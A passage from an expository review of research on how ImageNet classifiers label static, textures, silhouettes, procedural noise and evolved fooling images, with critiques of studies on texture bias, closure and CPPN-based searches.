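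Moderate fading has little effect on most networks' accuracy. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) tested 88 networks on grey photographs at 20% contrast. Accuracy fell below 50% for twelve of them, including AlexNet, and hardly changed for the other 76. Networks seem to collapse onto a few labels only when almost nothing is left in the image.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered photographs with black squares of 16 by 16 pixels to test whether black is neutral to a classifier. Researchers often assume it is when they black out parts of a photograph to find out which parts matter. When the team covered half of each photograph at random, ResNet-50's labels shifted from a roughly even spread towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The entropy of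 the labels fell steadily as they added squares. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

A photograph half covered by a grid of black squares looks rather like a crossword, and the researchers call that label "not totally unreasonable". Squares in ImageNet's average colour, in a random colour or filled with random pixels had much the same effect, as did irregular patches that followed the outlines in the picture. Every image still showed part of a photograph, so we can't assume that black squares on an empty background would get the same labels.

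### Newer networks

Nobody seems to have published counts of the labels that ConvNeXt, Swin or any other recent ImageNet classifier gives to pure noise. The existing work on newer designs uses photographs with something added or removed.

Newer networks are better at recognising objects in noisy photographs than the networks of 2017 were. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) scored networks by how much of their accuracy they kept when noise was added. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.962 and Swin-L, a vision transformer, 0.957, against 0.752 for ResNet18 and 0.660 for VGG11. Because the test used photographs of objects, these scores don't show which labels the networks give to images of noise alone.

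Vision transformers also did better with black squares. Jain and colleagues trained ViT-S, a small transformer, on the same photographs as ResNet-50, and the transformer's labels stayed far more varied and closer to the original ones. The effect was strongest when they deleted the covered squares from the transformer's input, which a convolutional network can't do because it needs a complete grid of pixels, but it remained large when they painted the squares black. The researchers point out that a transformer can give weight to some regions and ignore others. The test may also have been easier for ViT-S because the squares coincided with the patches into which it divides an image, so no patch was part black and part photograph. An image of pure static has no better region to give weight to, so a transformer may assign it one particular label as often as any convolutional network does.

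### Why one label wins

The last layer computes the logit of label $k$ as

$$z_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_k$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ holds the features of the image, $\mathbf{w}_k$ the weights for that label, and $b_k$ a constant called the bias. If static contained nothing that the network had learned to respond to, $\mathbf{h}$ would be close to zero, every logit would be close to its bias, and the label with the largest bias would win.

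Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, tested this explanation on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. The network labelled nearly all random noise "bird", but "bird" did not have the largest bias and the term $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h}$ was not small, so both parts of the explanation fail for that network. The explanation is also unlikely to hold for ImageNet networks, because their earlier layers add constants of their own, so even a blank image produces nonzero features at the last layer. Biases can still affect labels in principle, since when the white-noise researchers raised the final bias of a digit in their MNIST network, the network gave that label to more noisy images. None of these studies compared the biases of an ImageNet classifier with its labels for static, though this would be easy to do.

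A second proposal is that some classes serve as a default. A network that separates cats from dogs only needs to detect dogs and label everything else "cat". Two-class networks that Dai trained behave much like this. The cat-and-dog network labelled 100% of noise images "cat", along with 93.1% of ships, 91.9% of planes and 85.7% of frogs. Only horses were mostly labelled "dog". *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* proposes the same idea for larger networks and calls the default a "complementary class".

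Dai retrained the CIFAR-10 network from new starting weights, then switched to VGG-16, and got "bird" every time, which suggests that the label comes from the training photographs rather than the network. The complementary-class paper tested four other networks on 100 noise images. One labelled them all "bird" and another labelled them all "cat". The other two gave mostly "cat", with "bird" for the remaining 23% and 5%. The training photographs seem to limit the label to two of CIFAR-10's ten classes without determining which of the two a network gives.

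The explanation of why those classes become defaults is weaker. For CIFAR-10, the paper suggests that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and postures that the network can't link them to specific features. For ImageNet it suggests nearly the reverse, that "chain mail", "doormat" and the rest are defaults because they contain only basic shapes such as grids and squares. Because the defaults are explained as the most varied classes in one data set and the plainest in the other, it is hard to predict from this which classes will become defaults. Dai also grouped the CIFAR-10 photographs by similarity and found nothing special about the birds.

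In the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, the category a network chose most often under noise was usually not the one it chose most often at low contrast. This is evidence against both a fixed default class and a preference for the class with the largest bias, since either should produce the same label on every kind of empty image. It suggests that the label depends on what the image contains, even when that is only noise.

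The remaining explanation is resemblance. Chain mail, doormats, prayer rugs, window screens and denim all fill the frame with fine, regular detail, and so does static. If as many as 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels name surfaces of this kind, four networks picking labels at random would all choose from that group about once in 10,000 tries. Such agreement is actually more likely than that, because the networks learned from the same photographs and anyone who draws up the group after seeing the results will be sure to include the labels the networks gave. Resemblance doesn't explain the kites and envelopes of Inception-v4 or the cats and birds of CIFAR-10, although a network with only ten classes of animals and vehicles has no labels for such surfaces. It does explain why ResNet-50 labelled black squares as crosswords and mazes, since the label changed to suit the pattern.

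Training can remove at least some of these effects. After Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on photographs with half of each blacked out, it changed its labels much less often when the same squares covered parts of an image. Geirhos and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training on one kind of noise could make a network more accurate than humans on that noise, but training on uniform noise did not help with scattered black and white dots.

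Enlarging the grain of the static from one pixel to two, four and eight, while keeping its brightness and contrast fixed, would directly test whether resemblance explains the label. If the fine texture produces "window screen", ResNet50's label should shift towards coarser patterns as the grain grows. The label would stay the same if it came from a default class or a dominant bias.

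## Textures, repeated patterns and the question of shape

Photographs of chain mail, doormats and window screens fill the frame with fine, regular detail, which may be why several networks give those labels to static. Researchers can test this idea more closely with textures, because people can name the kinds, such as dots, stripes and hexagons, and compare each kind with the label it receives.

### How small pieces of evidence add up

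A network can recognise many objects without any information about how their parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed this by building a network that has no such information. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 modified so that it computes features separately for each small square of the image, 33 by 33 pixels in the largest version. It scores every square for each of the 1,000 labels and averages the scores:

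$$z_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h}_m + b_k\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_m$ holds the features of square $m$, and $M$ is the number of squares. The average doesn't depend on where the squares lie, but the correct label was still among the five highest-scoring labels for 87.6% of ImageNet test photographs, against about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With squares of 17 pixels the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

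Averaging scores across an image favours repeated patterns. Suppose that any square containing hexagonal cells scores 10 for "honeycomb", and that every other score is 0. A photograph in which the comb fills 60% of the frame has a honeycomb logit of 6 and a confidence of 29%. A drawn hexagonal grid that covers the whole frame has a logit of 10 and a confidence of 96%. In Brendel and Bethge's example, five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

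Ordinary networks work like this only in part. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept the small-scale detail but destroyed the layout, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. People found the scrambled images much harder, but the scrambling method matches statistics of a network's hidden layers, which probably makes the images easier for VGG-16 than for a person. When Brendel and Bethge blanked out several parts of a photograph, the effects on VGG-16's logits nearly added up if the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. The effects added up less well in deeper networks. ResNet-50 also averages its features over the image before the last layer, but each feature can depend on a large part of the picture, so the sum above is an approximation for ResNet-50.

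### Forty-seven textures and their labels

Hoak and McDaniel tested ResNet50 and ResNet152 on the 47 categories of the Textures collection. The table gives the most common label for eight of the categories and the share of images that received it.

| Texture | ResNet50 | ResNet152 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| honeycombed | honeycomb, 73.1% | honeycomb, 75.3% |
| cobwebbed | spider web, 65.5% | spider web, 69.1% |
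| waffled | waffle iron, 42.7% | waffle iron, 53.3% |
| striped | zebra, 38.1% | zebra, 42.6% |
| spiralled | coil, 29.6% | coil, 47.1% |
| dotted | bib, 24.8% | bib, 41.5% |
| zigzagged | maze, 15.3% | pillow, 24.3% |
| scaly | honeycomb, 13.5% | honeycomb, 9.4% |

These textures are photographs, so they provide only indirect evidence of how classifiers label computed patterns. A photograph of dots usually also shows cloth, folds and shadows, any of which may affect the label.

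ResNet50 and ResNet152 have the same most common label for 38 of the 47 textures. On static, each of the four networks tested had a different most common label. This may be partly because ResNet50 and ResNet152 have nearly the same design, while the four networks tested on static do not. But the difference also fits the idea that a texture contains something the networks learned to associate with a particular label from the training photographs, and that static contains much less of it.

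"Bib" was the most common label for both the dotted and the polka-dotted images, though most people wouldn't associate dots with bibs. Hoak and McDaniel looked through some of ImageNet's bib photographs and easily found bibs with polka dots. The network seems to have learned to treat dots as evidence of a bib because people often make and photograph bibs with dots on them. However, the researchers didn't count the dotted bibs or check how many pillows and shower curtains in the training photographs also have dots.

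Brendel and Bethge found similar behaviour in their BagNets. The image patches that counted most towards "tench", a large fish, often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up the fish for the camera. Lettering counted towards "book jacket", even on a T-shirt.

Hoak and McDaniel were also surprised that no fish or reptile was among the top labels for the scaly images, which appear to show the scales of these animals. The most common label was "honeycomb", followed by "tile roof" and "wool", and the researchers concluded that the network had no association between scales and any fish or reptile. The published figures are too limited to establish this, because they cover only the top three labels, which account for 27% of the scaly images. ImageNet divides reptiles and fish into dozens of species, so the network could have labelled a large share of the other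 73% as snakes and lizards without any one species reaching the top three. Adding up the labels for all reptiles and fish would settle whether the network associates scales with these animals.

ResNet50 gives some labels to many different kinds of surface. "Velvet" is among its top three labels for 19 of the 47 textures, including blotchy, marbled, stained and wrinkled ones. *Using Filter Banks in Convolutional Neural Networks for Texture Classification* (2016) identified a set of texture-like ImageNet classes, among them velvet, wool, honeycomb, stone wall, shower curtain and window screen. Classes from that set come first for at least 20 of the 47 textures. A "velvet" label is therefore poor evidence of a specific feature. "Waffle iron" is much better evidence because it is in the top three for only one texture.

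### Synthetic textures

The same group later repeated the test on a much larger scale with synthetic images. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, used 362,880 of them in 56 classes and tested eight networks, including ConvNeXt. They scored each pair of texture $i$ and label $j$ with a "texture association value":

$$\text{TAV}_{ij} = P^{T}_{ij}\,(1 - H^{T}_{i})\;P^{O}_{ij}\,(1 - H^{O}_{j})$$

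$P^{T}_{ij}$ is the texture-object association used above, the share of the texture's images that receive the label. $P^{O}_{ij}$ is the share of images given the label that come from the texture. The two $H$ terms are entropies, which must be scaled from 0 to 1 for the formula to make sense. They lower the score when a texture's images are spread over many labels or when a label is given to many textures, as "velvet" is.

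Many of the highest-scoring pairs are obvious, such as braided textures with "knot", spiralled with "coil", waffled with "waffle iron" and grids with "window screen". On ResNet50, the highest-scoring labels for stripes are "chime", "solar dish", "radiator" and "pencil box", and the highest for dots and polka dots is "strainer". "Zebra" is absent from the strongest pairs for stripes, as is "bib" from those for dots. The score is not simply the share of images given a label, so some striped images may still have received "zebra". But the change from the first study supports the suspicion that many of its "zebra" labels came from actual zebras, and suggests that the link between dots and "bib" depended partly on the cloth.

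ResNet50 labelled over 25,000 of these texture images with a confidence above 96%. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture alone is enough for a confident label, though that is true of roughly 7% of their images. On static, by contrast, Inception-v4's confidence in its top label averaged about 8%.

In the second half of the study, the researchers test whether texture also drives the labels of ordinary photographs, but their method has a serious problem. To decide which texture a photograph contains, they compare the network's 1,000 probabilities for it with the typical response to each texture and pick the closest match. They report that networks are up to 66 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the usual texture for their class. Suppose a network correctly and confidently labels a photograph "waffle iron". Its probabilities then resemble its response to waffled textures,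 so the method assigns the photograph a waffled texture whatever it shows. If the network gets the label wrong, the method will probably assign another texture. Some gap in accuracy would therefore appear even if texture played no part.

The same objection applies to the finding that over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, which were chosen because networks confidently mislabel them, have a texture that doesn't match their true class. Ten students who chose among four textures for each photograph agreed with the method 61% of the time, where chance is 25%, so the method isn't arbitrary. Grouping the photographs by the students' answers would have avoided the circularity.

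### The cue-conflict experiment

Much of this work starts from the general claim that networks classify images by texture, while people classify them by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made this claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images whose shape and texture came from different categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make 1,280 such images in 16 everyday categories, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started only from pictures that all four of their networks had labelled correctly, so errors couldn't be due to a network failing to recognise the original picture.

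They then counted how many of the answers named the shape and how many named the texture:

| | Shape | Texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages exclude the substantial number of answers that named neither the shape nor the texture. They show only which of the two a network favours when it names one of them, a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

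The preference for texture also depends on the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images gave shape answers 81% of the time, compared with 22% after training on ordinary ImageNet. A BagNet restricted to 9-by-9-pixel squares had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version. Classifying ordinary ImageNet therefore seems to require little information about shape.

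### Silhouettes, outlines and glass animals

In the same year, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar experiment with a rather different result. The researchers filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and left the background plain. VGG-19's top label matched the shape for five of them, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. Its top three labels for an aeroplane covered in otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

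VGG-19 could choose from all 1,000 labels in this experiment, whereas Geirhos and colleagues sorted the answers into 16 categories, so it had many more ways to name neither the shape nor the texture. The texture also covered less of the picture than in Geirhos's images. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from Baker's group, describes the result as networks classifying by texture, which is a stronger claim than four images out of 40 can support.

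Baker and colleagues then removed the competing textures. They tested VGG-19 on glass figurines, outline drawings and solid black silhouettes, all of which people recognize easily. Its top label was correct for none of the 20 figurines, none of the 40 outlines and 12 of the 40 silhouettes. The same wrong labels recurred for the outlines, with "envelope" ranked first or second for 14 of them and "corkscrew" for 10. The researchers explain the "envelope" labels by noting that a photograph of a white envelope is also a white area with a few thin dark lines. The outline drawings are probably the closest anyone has come to testing simple shapes on a blank background.

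Colour affected VGG-19's labels more than it should have if the network were using the objects' outlines. The network labelled a red cannon "fire engine", for example. The correct label was among its top five for 20 of the black silhouettes, but for only nine when the same shapes were red and seven when they were white on black.

Some of the errors suggested that the network responds to short stretches of contour. It labelled a black silhouette of a bear, simplified to mostly straight edges, "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". To test this, Baker and colleagues cut up six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and rearranged the parts. The correct label stayed in the network's top five for five of the six, and the sixth, a shirt, was labelled "sweatshirt". People who saw the rearranged shapes for a second recognised 23% of them. When the researchers instead gave the original shapes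 jagged edges, the network failed to recognise them, but people had little difficulty. Six images are very few, and the correct label's probability was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact shapes than for the rearranged ones. But the two changes had opposite effects on the network and on people, which is hard to explain if both use the overall shape.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the cue-conflict result. They point out that style transfer carries over colour and bits of outline along with the texture, and applies the texture to the background as well as the object. A network that adds up local evidence will favour whichever cue covers more of the picture. The human participants in that experiment also answered by clicking on category icons, which show shapes and may have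 nudged them towards shape answers.

Their alternative is to remove one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories and altered them in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts the shapes of parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduces texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

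| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Smoothing reduces every network's accuracy modestly, while the fine shuffle reduces some networks' accuracy greatly. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet50 kept under the fine shuffle, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, nearly matched people. In a further test, when the researchers removed two features at once, accuracy was higher with only shape left than with only texture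 left.

The comparison between columns is less reliable than it looks because the alterations differ in strength. By the paper's measurements, typical smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. A network that relied on texture might still do quite well with half of it. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet50 had labelled with the greatest confidence, which may make all the networks look more robust than they are.

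The fine shuffle is also weak evidence against Brendel and Bethge. Its pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel squares fit inside a single piece, and the rest contain a cut. A BagNet, which has no information about overall shape, should therefore do badly on these images too.

Part of the dispute is over the definitions of texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, although each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues would presumably call that outline local shape. The distinction nearly disappears for a hexagonal grid, since a hexagon is a small shape and the grid is a repeated pattern. The experimental results agree more closely than the papers' titles do. Older networks rely heavily on detail within a few dozen pixels, whether it is called texture or local shape, and several newer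 ones rely on it less.

### Three corners of a triangle

One line of evidence suggests that networks do register arrangements larger than a few dozen pixels. People who see only the three corners of a triangle tend to see the whole triangle, an effect that psychologists call closure. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, looked for it in Inception, using 992 computed images of complete triangles, of aligned corners and of the same corners turned out of line. Their measure compares the features in the network's second-to-last layer:

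$$C = s\big(f(a), f(c)\big) - s\big(f(d), f(c)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the features of an image, $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two sets of features, and $a$, $c$ and $d$ are the aligned, complete and disordered versions. A positive value means that aligned corners are closer to a complete triangle than disordered ones are. The complete triangle was always rotated and shifted relative to the fragments, so that overlapping pixels couldn't produce the effect.

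The average was positive and rose as the edges left at the corners lengthened from 5% to 50% of each side. It was zero in an identical network trained on white noise, and Inception trained on photographs with shuffled pixels also showed no closure. An untrained network showed a weaker effect, so the network's design contributes to closure even without training.

Other groups disagree about whether networks show closure. *Finding Closure* (2024) collects results ranging from no effect to one that lasts until about 30% of the figure is hidden. *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) tested networks on ten kinds of polygon and found that the networks' accuracy fell sharply with only 10% of the outline missing.

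These findings can all be true, because Kim and colleagues measured internal features and the polygon test measured labels. A network may encode how three corners line up even if that information has little effect on which of the 1,000 labels it outputs, none of which is "triangle". Baker's results need similar caution, because they show that overall shape had little influence on the label, but an earlier layer may still contain a feature for it.

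### Perlin noise, Gabor noise, fractals and shaders

There seem to be no published label counts for Perlin noise, fractals or shader images shown to an ImageNet classifier on their own. The closest case is the white-noise study, whose researchers made a million small images by mixing Gabor wavelets. They report how many labels the networks used, but not which ones were common.

What does exist is a test in which Co and colleagues added procedural noise to photographs. They made 1,000 patterns of Perlin noise and 1,000 of Gabor noise, and added each faintly, by at most 16 of the 256 brightness levels, to 5,000 photographs. Gabor noise is a sum of Gabor wavelets scattered at random over the image. Each has the form

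$$g = e^{-\pi r^2/w^2}\,\cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $r$ is a pixel's distance from the centre of the wavelet, $d$ is that distance measured only across the stripes, $w$ sets how far the wavelet extends, and $\lambda$ is the spacing of its stripes. With Perlin noise, many of the wrong labels were "brain coral", and "maze" and "shower curtain" were also frequent. All three objects have winding or wavy bands, like the noise. Inception v3 or a similar network correctly labelled an image of a tabby cat with a confidence of 0.706. With the noise added, its top label was "shower curtain" at 0.236, followed by "tabby" at 0.157.

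Gabor noise did not consistently produce any one label across the networks. One Gabor pattern made Inception v3 mislabel 61.8% of the photographs, and 37.8% of those errors were "window screen", or about 23% of all the photographs. Another pattern caused nearly as many errors, but its most common label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0% of them. The second pattern is much more typical, since for about 90% of the Gabor patterns the most common wrong label applied to no more than 9% of the photographs. Co and colleagues had expected the noise to push photographs towards labels with a similar texture, but this held for only a few patterns.

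Gabor noise changes networks' labels far more often than random noise of the same strength. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, found that a typical Gabor pattern changed VGG-19's label on 55.5% of photographs, against 21.0% for random noise. For Inception v3 the figures were 34.9% and 13.2%. The filters in a network's first layer often look like Gabor patches, so this noise may activate them unusually strongly. That would explain why the label changes, but not which label replaces it.

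Every one of these images still contained a photograph, so the labels are at best a hint of how classifiers would label the noise alone. Hoak and colleagues also found brain coral among the strongest labels for synthetic marbled textures, and Perlin noise passed through a sine wave looks a good deal like marble. Brain coral would therefore be a reasonable first guess for Perlin noise on its own. Even a guess is difficult for fractals and shader programs because their images vary so much.

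Procedural images share some structure with photographs, which is why Baradad and colleagues trained networks on fractals, dead-leaves images and other computed pictures. They expect fractals to reproduce patterns found in photographs, because fractals capture some of the geometry of natural objects. This shared structure may explain why a network trained on photographs responds strongly to some computed patterns.

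### From a label to a feature

If a network labels a hexagonal grid "honeycomb", something in the grid is enough to raise that logit above the other 999. The hexagons are the obvious candidate, but the line spacing, the contrast or a yellow colour might also be enough. Even if the hexagons produce the label, the network may not need them to recognise a photograph of real honeycomb, where wax, bees and a wooden frame may provide most of the evidence.

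Altering the pattern can help distinguish between the candidate explanations. An experimenter could replace the hexagons with squares or circles while keeping the spacing, contrast and colour the same. If the top label is still "honeycomb", the feature isn't specific to hexagons. Covering only part of the frame with the grid would test the adding-up account, which predicts that the logit falls roughly in proportion as the grid's area shrinks. Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar by removing repeated elements from evolved patterns. Recording the logits is better than recording only the top-1 label, because the label can stay the same after a large drop in its logit if no other label was close, or change after a tiny drop.

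Testing whether the network uses the same feature on photographs requires editing photographs. For bibs, one could erase the dots from dotted bibs, add dots to plain ones, and measure the "bib" logit after each edit. The erased areas should match the surrounding cloth, since plain black patches themselves produce labels such as "crossword puzzle". Counting the dotted bibs in ImageNet's training set would also help, and one person could do it in an afternoon, since the set has at most 1,300 photographs of bibs.

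## Evolved patterns that networks label with near certainty

An experimenter can also start from a label and search for a pattern that produces it. Nguyen and colleagues did this for all 1,000 ImageNet labels at once, with AlexNet as the classifier. They found many abstract designs, which they called fooling images, that people can't identify but that AlexNet labelled with at least 99.99% confidence.

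### How a CPPN draws a picture

Most of the images came from CPPNs, which here turned each pixel's coordinates into a hue, a saturation and a brightness. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that one CPPN draws only one picture, whereas a single modern image generator can produce any number.

A very small CPPN for brightness alone might compute

$$b(x,y) = \sigma\bigl(3e^{-(2x)^2} + 2\sin(9y) - 2\bigr)$$

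where $x$ and $y$ run from −1 to 1 and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is a stack of horizontal bands that are brightest along the vertical midline and fade equally to the left and right. Changing the 9 to 18 doubles the number of bands across the whole picture, so one small mutation can redraw everything while keeping the design regular.

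For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images using a "direct" encoding, which stores every pixel's color values, or 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers per image. These images start as random static. Each mutation changes some of the numbers independently, so it practically never adds a line or repeats a shape.

### One round of mutation and selection

The search method, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one place for each of the 1,000 labels. Each place holds the image with the highest probability for that label so far. One round has four steps:

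1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Copy it and mutate the copy, for example by changing a weight in its CPPN or adding a node.
3. Draw the copy, run it through AlexNet and record all 1,000 probabilities, averaged over ten crops and mirror images of the picture.
4. Compare each probability with the record for that label, and put the copy in every place where it beats the record.

Suppose the stored "bagel" image has a probability of 0.80 for "bagel", and the stored "pretzel" image has 0.12 for "pretzel". A mutated copy of the bagel image gets 0.60 for "bagel" and 0.30 for "pretzel". It scores too low to replace the bagel image but becomes the new pretzel image, and later mutations can build on it. A search for "bagel" alone would have discarded it. Nguyen and colleagues found that searching for one label at a time gave the same results, so the archive of stored images mainly saves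 computing time.

The CPPNs start with no nodes between input and output. Mutations add nodes over time, so the search tries simple pictures first.

### The results on AlexNet

After 5,000 generations, CPPN images had a median confidence of 88.11% across the 1,000 labels. Images evolved pixel by pixel had a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although they reached at least 99% for 45 labels. For comparison, the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports that AlexNet's median confidence on the 50,000 ordinary test photographs was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for those it labelled correctly. The typical CPPN image in the final archive therefore got about the same confidence as a correctly labelled photograph.

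These images were optimised through a large search. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025), which repeated the experiment, lists 400 images per generation as the original setting, which makes two million CPPN images in one run. AlexNet scored every image for every label, so each image in the final archive is the best of two million for its label, and most of the two million descended from earlier winners. The 88.11% is therefore not an estimate of AlexNet's confidence on random CPPN patterns. The first generation, before any selection, would give a better estimate.

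The low figure for directly encoded pixels may partly be due to the mutation rate. Each number had a 10% chance of changing at first, and this chance halved every 1,000 generations. After 14,000 generations the average number of changes per mutation was

$$196{,}608 \times \frac{0.1}{2^{14}} \approx 1.2$$

and in the last thousand generations only about one copy in 27 differed from its parent at all. The search had almost stopped well before it ended.

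### The same searches on newer networks

Gupta and colleagues ran both searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They ran each search first with the original settings and then for much longer. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 labels.

| Search | Images tried per label | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPPN, original | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
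| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Pixels, original | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Pixels, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The AlexNet medians at the original settings are close to those of Nguyen and colleagues. With a longer search, the pixel images matched or nearly matched the CPPN images, except on ViT-B/16, where they were ahead from the start. The original gap between the two methods on AlexNet was therefore due to the length of the search, and regular patterns aren't necessary for high confidence.

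SPOOF, the method in the last row, is simpler than the other two methods. It starts from a black image, sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random number, and keeps the change if it raises the probability of the chosen label. After 50,000 attempts, fewer than 4% of the pixels had changed. The method never succeeded for about 11% of AlexNet's labels, which the medians do not show, and its mean confidence on AlexNet was 75.42%.

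Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 the easiest of the three networks to fool. It is clearly the easiest to fool with pixel noise, but AlexNet labeled CPPN images with higher confidence. Differences in the networks' general confidence may also affect the comparison.

They also conclude that high-confidence images are abundant in the space of noise, though the experiment shows only that a search can reach them easily. Static that Hechtlinger and colleagues sampled without searching got low confidence. The two results are compatible because a confidently labelled image can lie very close to an ordinary piece of static. In *Confusing Deep Convolution Networks by Relabelling*, Robinson and Graham (2015) started from random static, followed GoogLeNet's gradients towards a chosen label, and got a confident label by changing the pixels by roughly 3% of the brightness range.

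### What the patterns contain

Many of the CPPN images have colours or parts typical of their label. The "starfish" image is orange and blue, like a starfish in water. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. The search rewards anything that raises one label above the other 999, so an image can score highly without the rest of the object. On MNIST, images evolved to be classified as a "1" tend to have vertical bars, and those evolved to be classified as a "2" often have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

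A few of the evolved ImageNet images look like their label, including a matchstick, a ping-pong ball and a chain-link fence. Visitors to the website Picbreeder also produced recognisable objects with CPPNs, by breeding the images they liked over time. AlexNet's top label for these was often related to the name the visitor had given the picture. The use of CPPNs therefore does not explain why most of the fooling images are unrecognisable.

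Many of the images repeat one element. CPPNs tend to produce repetition anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies to test whether the repetition raised AlexNet's confidence. In many images, confidence fell slightly. They infer that networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned the structure should be less confident when an image contains, for example, many pairs of fox ears.

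The direction of the change fits the idea, suggested by Brendel and Bethge's BagNets, that networks add up evidence from separate parts of an image. Its size is hard to judge from confidence alone. If the other 999 logits are equal, a confidence of 99.99% requires the top logit to lead them by about 16.1, while 99% requires a lead of 11.5. Erasing the copies could therefore remove more than a quarter of the lead while lowering confidence by only about one percentage point.

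Images for related labels resemble each other. In one run, three kinds of lizard had nearly the same pattern, and so did three kinds of toy dog. This is partly because a single image can take several places in the archive, and its descendants will look alike. Another run produced a different pattern for the same lizards. Each pattern is therefore only one of many that can produce the label, and none should be taken as a picture of what AlexNet has learned about lizards.

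### Why dogs and cats score low

The search did worst on the dog and cat labels. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that ImageNet has so many photographs of these animals that the network has learned them more thoroughly and is harder to fool. No single breed has more photographs than other classes do, so this explanation holds only if the network learns something from the roughly 150,000 dog photographs as a group that helps it recognize each breed.

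The other explanation is competition within the softmax formula. A pattern that suggests fur and a dark nose will raise the logits of many breeds together. If 119 other breeds have equal logits and everything else is far behind, the chosen breed has to lead them by

$$\ln(99 \times 119) \approx 9.4$$

to reach a confidence of 99%. The search therefore has to find something that separates a Japanese spaniel from a Blenheim spaniel, while a grid of buttons has few close competitors.

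Summing each image's probabilities across all the dog breeds would help decide between the two explanations. A total close to 1 would support the second, because it would mean the search succeeded in producing "dog" and failed only to single out a breed, while a low total would favour the first.

### Do the images work on another network?

Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same network from different random starting weights and evolved 1,000 CPPN images on each. On average, the other copy gave 64.4% of the images the same top-1 label. Because the images were spread over all 1,000 labels, about 0.1% would match by chance, regardless of how often the second network used each label, so Cohen's kappa is also about 0.64. The match was much lower between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet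 did so for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

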